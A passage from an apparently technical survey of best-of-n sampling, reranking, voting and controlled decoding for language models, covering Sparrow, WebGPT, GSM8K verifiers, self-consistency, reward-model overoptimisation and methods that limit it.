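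Filters also have drawbacks. A filter can reject a candidate that scores 0.79 and keep one that scores 0.81, although no scorer is precise enough to tell them apart. If every candidate fails, a filter leaves nothing to return, whereas choosing the candidate with the highest total score always leaves one.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow multiplied its scores. For each turn, the version that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, tested wrote eight candidates. It wrote four directly, and based the other four on passages from two Google searches. A preference model estimated which reply people would like best. A rule model estimated the probability that the reply followed each of a list of rules, such as not offering financial advice. The combined score was

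R = [1 / (1 + exp(r_avg − r))] × (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)^(1/n)

where r is the reply's preference score, r_avg is the average preference score, and q_i is the probability that the reply follows rule i.

Sparrow's formula could rank a reply that breaks a rule above one that breaks none if people like it more, as a sum can. A zero for any rule makes the whole score zero, but the nth root greatly reduces the penalty for a probable violation. With the 23 rules used in Sparrow's training, a reply that has a 99% chance of breaking one rule and no chance of breaking the others gets a rule factor of 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82. If people like the reply somewhat more than average, with a preference score one point higher, the preference factor rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The total is then 0.60, compared with 0.50 for an average reply that breaks no rules.

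When Sparrow chose among eight candidates, raters found 78% of its replies with evidence plausible and supported, compared with 68% when it chose between two. People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure reflects both reranking and reinforcement learning, which trained the model itself to produce high-scoring replies. Reranking also had an effect of its own, since raters preferred reranked replies from all three versions of the model, including two without reinforcement learning. The scores also determined whether Sparrow showed evidence at all, and this choice matched raters' judgments about 90% of the time.

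"Supported" here means that the quoted passage convinced the rater. Some of the team fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. Training and reranking did not improve how well Sparrow followed some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. The team's explanations include that convincing web pages backed up bad answers, and that preference raters had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them.

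### WebGPT's 64 answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write one-paragraph answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They trained a reward model to score the answers, using about 16,000 comparisons in which people had judged two answers to the same question. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Smaller models wrote 16 and 4, which the team had found to be an efficient use of computation for their size.

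People preferred the selected answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time. They preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the team removed all references so that the two looked alike. Ties counted as half in both comparisons. The underlying model learned by imitating the demonstrators, so one would not expect imitation alone to take it past 50% against them.

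The clearest evidence that selection itself helps comes from a comparison with single answers from the same model. People preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by a reward model, in 68% of cases. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58%, and adding it to best-of-64 brought little further gain. The team suggests that one advantage of many attempts is that the model can visit many more websites and then judge what it found.

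Raters considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness together, so none of these percentages measures accuracy alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

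### Verifiers for school mathematics

In mathematics, a scorer can learn from right and wrong answers instead of people's preferences. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, created the GSM8K problem set for this purpose. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these marks. For a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier rated highest.

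A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems that gave only one solution. The largest model with a verifier solved 55% of the test problems. OpenAI reported that a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. Verifiers did not help when there were few training problems, probably because the verifiers memorised the answers.

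The candidates have to be varied enough to include a correct one. Cobbe and colleagues trained their solution writer for only two passes through the training problems. With more passes, its single best attempt kept improving, but the chance of a correct answer among 100 attempts fell because the attempts became too alike. They also found that a large writer with a small verifier did much better than a small writer with a large verifier. They suspect that verifiers often rely on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning closely.

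Wrong solutions can also have the features that a verifier relies on, and the more solutions the system draws, the more likely it is to find a wrong one that the verifier rates highly. With the smaller model, accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. Letting several top-rated solutions vote on the answer gave better results than using only the top-rated one. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

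### Choosing by agreement

Voting also works without a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions per problem, and returned the most common final answer. This method, self-consistency, needs no training and no scorer. They compared it with a single solution from greedy decoding. The results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, were:

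| Test | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3 had scored 35% after training on the problems and 55% with a verifier of the same size. The figures show that agreement alone can improve accuracy about as much as a trained scorer, but not that voting beats verifiers, because the models differ. Weak models gained less from voting, and one with 20 billion parameters went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

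"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tested weighting each solution's vote by the probability the model gave it. With probabilities averaged per token, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than with a plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Meena's ranking by likelihood would have had the same problem with mathematics.

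Votes need answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For free text, minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that translation researchers used long before chatbots, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. Each candidate's score is its average similarity to the others:

score(y) = [u(y, y_1) + … + u(y, y_(n−1))] / (n − 1)

Here y_1 to y_(n−1) are the other candidates and u is a measure of similarity, such as the share of words in common. The idea is that the candidates are a sample of what a good answer might look like, so the one closest to all the others has the lowest expected error. Suppose a system has four candidates with these similarities:

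| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.17 |

The method returns A. If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the method picks a candidate with the most common answer, as in self-consistency. Computation grows faster than with a scorer because the system compares every pair, which means 120 pairs for 16 candidates and 2,016 for 64. A crude similarity measure also leads to the same problem that Falke and colleagues encountered. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" share almost all their words, so a measure based on words would count them as agreeing.

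### When the majority is wrong

Agreement among replies is evidence that an answer is correct if correct solutions tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can then succeed even if the model is right only 30% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, 40 samples contain on average 12 votes for the right answer and about three for each wrong one.

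Suppose that 45% of samples give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 40 samples is right only about 13% of the time, and a vote among 400 almost never. Accuracy on questions like this one falls as the number of samples grows, although the survey also describes it as rising steadily. A benchmark score can still rise, as long as questions on which the right answer is the most common outnumber the others.

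Misconceptions, unlike slips in arithmetic, tend to produce the same wrong answer in many samples. Nakano and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that a model has learned by imitating people from those it produces by imitating them badly. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Many people have written that, so more samples would probably repeat it. Candidates can also share an error because they draw on the same misleading web page or misread the question in the same way.

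If 39 of 40 candidates repeat a superstition and one rejects it, a majority vote returns the superstition, but a good trained scorer can still choose the one that rejects it. But a scorer can misjudge replies too, as the decline beyond 400 candidates showed, and it may have learned from people who believe the superstition. If all 40 candidates are wrong, neither method can return a right answer.

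### Measuring the accuracy of long answers

A long answer is harder to rank than the answer to an arithmetic problem because it usually mixes true and false claims. Automatic tools break an answer into claims, look for evidence on each, and report precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A system could also rank its candidates by precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined how reliable these scores are for comparing methods meant to make models more accurate.

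Factual precision scores depend heavily on choices that have little to do with truth. For methods that write long responses, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of general instructions. Checking the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points and changed which methods scored highest. One method, FAITH, scored 0.101 on the general instructions because a response with no checkable claims counts as zero. Without those responses it scored 0.781, which implies that about seven in eight of its responses made no checkable claims.

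Each of these choices would change which answer a reranker shows the user. Precision favours an answer with one safe, true claim (100%) over an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 (90%), so ranking by precision may not identify the more useful answer. The tool that checks the claims can also make errors. Where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An answer it ranks highly therefore probably contains few false claims, but about a third of the claims it counts against other candidates may be true.

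The effects of reranking are smaller than these shifts. Choosing among eight candidates instead of two raised Sparrow's share of plausible and supported replies by 10 percentage points, on a measure based on human ratings. In the 2026 comparison, changing only the source of evidence moved precision by twice as much.

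## What best-of-n gains and where it fails, since 2020

Best-of-n improved WebGPT's answers, but OpenAI's mathematics verifiers lost accuracy when they had too many solutions to choose from. The gains follow from simple probability. Researchers took longer to explain the losses, and most methods for limiting them date from 2025 and 2026.

### What selection does to the replies

Each possible reply can be ranked by the share of the model's replies that score lower, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If no two replies tie, a single reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below a level u only if all n replies do, which has probability u^n, so its average rank is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of n also beats a fresh reply from the same model at most n/(n+1)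 of the time. Without ties, the rate is exactly n/(n+1), because each of the n+1 replies is equally likely to be the best.

These ranks depend only on the scorer. Whether the candidates include a reply that is actually good depends on the model. If each reply is good with probability p, all n are bad with probability (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one good reply is

1 − (1−p)^n

| n | Winner's average rank | At least one good reply, p = 0.1 | Average gain with a perfect scorer |
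|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 2.34 |

The last column gives the gain in standard deviations, assuming that quality follows a bell curve. Going from one candidate to four raises quality about as much as going from four to 27. If only one reply in a hundred is good, 16 candidates have a 15% chance of including a good one, and you need 299 candidates for a 95% chance.

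Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular reply y:

P_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Here F(y) is the probability that a single reply scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the model writes the highest-scoring reply 5% of the time, best-of-16 returns it with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. It returns a reply from the bottom half of the ranking less than once in 65,000 attempts.

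### How far selection moves the model

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each reply has one probability of coming from best-of-n and another of coming from the model in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the replies that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A procedure that discarded half of the model's replies and doubled the probability of the rest would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

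Stiennon and colleagues used a simple formula for best-of-n in their 2020 work on summarization, and many later papers adopted it:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Selection multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities is therefore log n + (n−1) × log u. The average of log u for the winner of n draws is −1/n, and substituting it gives the formula.

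This derivation assumes that each individual reply has a negligible probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer rates 1 higher. Best-of-n can at most make 1 certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates and keeps growing with n.

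The formula is nearly exact for long replies. If no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 1,000 candidates and a δ of one in a billion, that limit is 0.002 nats. The formula can be far off for short outputs, such as answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, because the same reply turns up many times among the candidates. In those cases, plots of quality against KL divergence that use the formula make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

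KL divergence measures how large a change is, regardless of whether it improves the replies. A scorer that ranked replies alphabetically would produce the same divergence as one that ranked them accurately by quality.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises. Measuring it takes so many quality judgements that collecting them from people is too expensive for a research team. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected replies by proxy score and measured the gold scores of the selected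 replies.

As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d), with d = √KL

where R is the gain in gold score over a single reply, α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. The peak is at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the curve gives:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
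|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

This curve peaks at about 150 candidates and returns to zero at about 24 million. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to results they already had.

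They discuss two main causes, the first of which is noise. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error, the highest scores come partly from quality and partly from lucky errors. When both follow normal distributions with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise shrinks the gain but never makes it negative.

The second cause can produce a decline, because a reward model learns from typical replies and selection favours unusual ones. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The team attributes most of the decline, and hence β, to such failures on unfamiliar replies. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

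One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, and the gold score dropped to −0.34 while the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the right answer, a sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but doesn't measure any difference between the gold model and human judgement.

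The same problem arises when developers use a reward model to train the language model. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more alike.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain cannot exceed

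σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons available for training the reward model, and q is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller quantity in braces sets the limit. For best-of-16, the first quantity limits the gain to at most 1.92σ, close to the 1.77σ that a perfect scorer achieves. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires increasing the number of comparisons from M to roughly M⁴.

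The team tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As in the 2022 study, the judge was a model, in this case a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The team increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the two larger proxies. The pattern persisted when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels. A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore usefully choose from more candidates, but should expect the best achievable quality to improve slowly.

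### Rare errors and pessimistic selection

A scorer can be accurate on almost every reply and still fail when n is large. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the scorer is exactly right about all the others. Best-of-16 then returns a worthless reply 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general theory. They compare best-of-n with an ideal way of answering the prompt, and measure coverage, meaning how likely the model is to write the ideal replies. The coverage coefficient C is a reply's ideal probability divided by its probability under the model, averaged over replies drawn from the ideal, so a lower C means better coverage. If the ideal is to return only the model's correct answers, in their usual proportions, and the model is right with probability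 p, then C is 1/p. The scorer's error ε is its root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary replies.

When true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the ideal is at most about

C/n + ε × √n

The first term shrinks as more candidates make a good reply more likely. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any reply up to n times as likely, including those scored inaccurately. The average squared error on the winners can therefore reach n times ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest near n = 160, at about 0.19. At n = 10,000 it reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless. The bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues also constructed examples in which the loss grows with √n. The best n varies by prompt, and developers generally do not know it.

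In their theory, no method can guarantee a loss much below √C × ε, which is about 0.03 in this example. They designed one that gets within a constant factor of that limit. It works as follows:

1. Draw n replies and score them.
2. Choose a caution setting β and find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1. This quantity is each reply's weight, so replies below the cutoff have a weight of zero.
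3. Go through the replies in order and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any reply could have.
4. Return the first accepted reply. In the experiments, the system fell back on best-of-n if it accepted none.

Suppose that a model's replies score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, and that β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.3 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The system returns a reply that scores 0.9 three quarters of the time and one that scores 0.5 otherwise. With a β of 0.05, it always returns a reply that scores 0.9. With a β of 1, the four scores have probabilities of 16%, 21%, 26% and 36%, which is not far from a random draw.

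This method is "pessimistic" because it allows for the possibility that a high score is wrong. With a β of 0.2, no reply can have a weight above 3.5, the weight for a perfect score of 1. The system therefore returns a worthless reply that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts at most about 0.35% of the time, however many replies it draws. Drawing more replies only brings the output closer to the intended probabilities. In best-of-n, raising n increases both the amount of searching and the reliance on the scorer.

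Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the small model Phi-3 Mini with 8,192 candidates. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single reply.

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | Armo, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | Gemma, 2 billion | +7.6 | +14.3 |
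| MATH | Llama, 3 billion | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The pessimistic method prevented clear harm from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones on GSM8K and MATH. Many of the differences, including the seven points on MMLU, were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the team used the best β for each case but kept n very large for best-of-n.

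### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it discourages every departure from the model's usual replies, including those that the reward model scores correctly. They prefer to lower the scores of individual replies that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

To detect such replies, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary replies. The network predicts well on replies similar to those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones. The system then ranks candidates by

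score − λ × prediction error

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which a high prediction error marks a situation as new and worth exploring. It needs prompts and sampled replies but no new human labels, and the extra computation is similar to that of scoring.

The team tested it with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST reward model. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

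| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other two tests. On those tests, however, the system did best when it returned the most familiar reply without using the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the score halved the accuracy at 512 candidates. The results show that familiarity is a useful signal and that this reward model was unreliable outside elementary mathematics. With a stronger reward model, the penalty would have less to correct.

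When the network learned to predict the output of a random network, the best accuracy at 512 candidates on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it learned to predict the reward model's own activity. A drawback is that the method also penalizes excellent but unusual solutions and does not penalize familiar mistakes.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Programmers often use a test suite in place of a reward model. The system generates programs until one passes the tests, then returns it. A failed attempt only adds time, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the gains from more attempts have a ceiling if the tests let some wrong programs through.

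Suppose that correct programs always pass, wrong ones pass with probability f, and the model writes a correct program with probability p. The share of passing programs that are correct is

p / [p + (1−p) × f]

If f is 5% and p is 10%, this share is 69%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but the first to pass still has a 31% chance of being wrong. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt does better than this weak model could with unlimited attempts.

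Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Several models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from problems with poor original tests. The wrong programs that passed tended to be less readable.

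The team then assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of c to a wrong one, and zero to returning nothing. Under these values, a passing program is worth using only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1+c). For a penalty of 4, the chance must exceed 80%, so the weak model's program in the example above is better discarded. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation included no penalty for computation. Easy problems tend to yield a correct program early. Those still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number of attempts was zero when the penalty exceeded 1.

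The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker for formal mathematics comes close to this. If it rejects some correct proofs, the system usually only has to make more attempts.

### Why more samples help on some problems

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation of why, with the same scorer, accuracy keeps rising on some problems and falls on others as n grows. It covers questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct reply beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ × √(2 log n). The outcome therefore depends mostly on the mean scores of correct and wrong replies when n is small, and on their standard deviations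 when n is large.

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | Correct replies | Rises |
| Correct replies | Wrong replies | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong replies | Correct replies | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong replies | Wrong replies | Falls |

In the second case, wrong replies catch up at approximately

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)]

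where c stands for correct and w for wrong. The result is extremely sensitive to the spreads. Suppose that correct replies score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at about 7 candidates. With 1.3 the number is about 260, and with 1.2 it is about 268,000.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct replies had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct replies had the higher average but wrong replies had the wider spread, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as n grows.

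Overall accuracy still rose, probably because for many problems the turning point lay beyond the largest number of candidates tested. With the reward model Skywork Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, but on the problems where overoptimisation occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problems that were getting worse.

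The team also used the theory to decide when to stop sampling. After at least 32 replies, the software fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher one as the correct replies. If the lower curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed, it stops and returns the best reply so far. With a maximum of 8,192 candidates, the results were:

| Reward model | Problems | Without early stopping | With early stopping | Samples saved |
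|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | All | 39.5% | 39.4% | 27.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | Overoptimised | 4.9% | 8.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | All | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | Overoptimised | 5.7% | 11.6% | – |

The rule used over a quarter fewer samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it recovered only part of the loss from overoptimisation. On the overoptimised problems, stopping at 32 candidates would have given 15.7% and 19.0%. The rule can also stop too early when wrong replies score higher on average but the scores of correct ones vary more, although this applied to only 1.4% of cases.

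### When plain best-of-n is enough

Plain best-of-n works well if the model writes good replies reasonably often and the scorer is reliable on the replies it compares. A few dozen candidates are then usually enough, and a set that small is unlikely to include one of the scorer's rare mistakes. Beirami and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1,000 candidates give very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

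Best-of-n suits questions with a single right answer. Huang and colleagues proved that it comes close to the best possible guarantee when no ideal reply needs its probability raised much more than the others. This condition holds if the goal is to return any of the model's correct answers, because selection has to raise the probability of each by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The first term of the loss then shrinks exponentially with n, and a suitable n is around (1/p) × log(1/ε). With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 candidates. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why their more complicated method often improved so little on best-of-n. They expect a larger difference in tasks such as judging whole proofs, where a right final answer is not enough.

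Developers should choose the number of candidates, n, by testing on separate problems with a measure of quality other than the scorer, because the scorer's rating of the selected answer rises with n even when quality is falling. The test should account for how much harm a wrong answer would do and show results for hard problems separately, since an average can hide a decline on them. If quality drops at large n, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Pessimistic selection is more useful when the scorer is weak, when the best n varies widely between prompts, or when the developer cannot measure quality reliably and so cannot tell where the decline begins.

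## Scoring a response before it is finished, since 2021

Best-of-n generates every candidate in full, including those that go wrong in the first sentence. A system can avoid much of this waste by scoring the text while the model is still writing it, then steering what follows or dropping the weak candidates. Scoring is harder, though, because the text is unfinished.

### Multiplying each token's probability

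Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a model to write text with a chosen property a, such as a formal style, without retraining the model. Ideally, the software would draw each token from its probability given that the finished text will have the property. Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

P(next token | prefix, a) = P(next token | prefix) × P(a | prefix + next token) / P(a | prefix)

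The language model supplies the first factor. A small classifier estimates the second, the chance that the finished text will have the property if this token comes next. The denominator is the same for every token, so the software can ignore it and rescale the products to add up to 1.

Suppose a company wants polite replies to its customers. The reply so far is "Your complaint is", and only three tokens could follow:

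| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a polite reply | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ridiculous | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| noted | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| important | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The products add up to 0.47, the denominator in the formula, which is the chance that the unmodified model would end up with a polite reply. With a perfect classifier and the same calculation at every token, every reply would be polite. The result would be the same as generating complete replies and discarding the impolite ones, but without having to generate any replies that are then discarded.

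To train FUDGE's classifier, Yang and Klein labelled each text by whether the complete version had the desired property, and gave every prefix of that text the same label. The classifier therefore learned to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished version would have the property. When the topic was space, FUDGE wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on its list of target words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. A simpler method that only raised the probability of the listed words tended to repeat them. Human raters found 49% of that method's texts on topic and rated their fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 75% and 4.2 for FUDGE.

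Another test was to complete a rhyming couplet in the right metre and end the sentence there. Given 154 lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, GPT-2 never succeeded, a version of GPT-2 with extra training succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired property, because the classifier makes mistakes and the software chooses from only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

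### Choosing among short blocks

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from yes-or-no properties to any reward. Its scorer estimates the value V of a prefix, which is the average reward of the finished response if the unmodified model writes the rest. The scorer can be trained to predict the finished text's reward from each prefix, as in FUDGE. The paper's own method instead trains it using the rule that a prefix's value must equal the average value after the next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the example above, that average is 0.47.

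The tokenwise version draws each token in proportion to

P(next token | prefix) × exp(λ × V)

where λ sets the strength of the steering. With λ = 2, "ridiculous" keeps a probability of 18%, and with λ = 5 it keeps 2%. The blockwise version instead writes K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and starts again from there.

In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the reply. Choosing among six blocks at a time produced replies about as long as best-of-50 did, at a similar KL divergence from the original model. Length is an unusually easy target because the reward contains no noise and measures exactly what the team wanted. When the goal was helpful and harmless conversation, tokenwise steering brought little improvement. Blockwise selection brought a substantial improvement, but it fell short of best-of-n both here and on summaries.

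The scorers' accuracy may explain the difference. On pairs of complete replies, the two prefix scorers matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Larger blocks also gave better results. The team stopped at 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-n would disappear with longer blocks.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on 1,024 prompts, choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward (the lowest among several objectives) than best-of-16 with 256-token replies. The comparison measured only the reward itself, so the improvement could reflect overoptimisation.

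### Dropping weak candidates early

Blockwise selection commits to one beginning after the first few tokens. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, keep many separate candidates and stop the weak ones. Each candidate takes up more memory as it grows, so a graphics processor (GPU) can hold far more beginnings than complete replies. The procedure has four steps:

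1. Start more candidates than the GPU could finish.
2. When its memory is nearly full, score all the partial replies with an ordinary reward model.
3. Drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates are complete, and return the one with the highest score.

In one example, the team drew 1,000 replies and scored them after 256 tokens. Stopping every reply that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the winner. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so the system drops a fixed fraction of the replies, which may include the one that would have won.

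With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the score that speculative rejection reached on one. The team also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the replies with those from best-of-120. The win rates were:

| Model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
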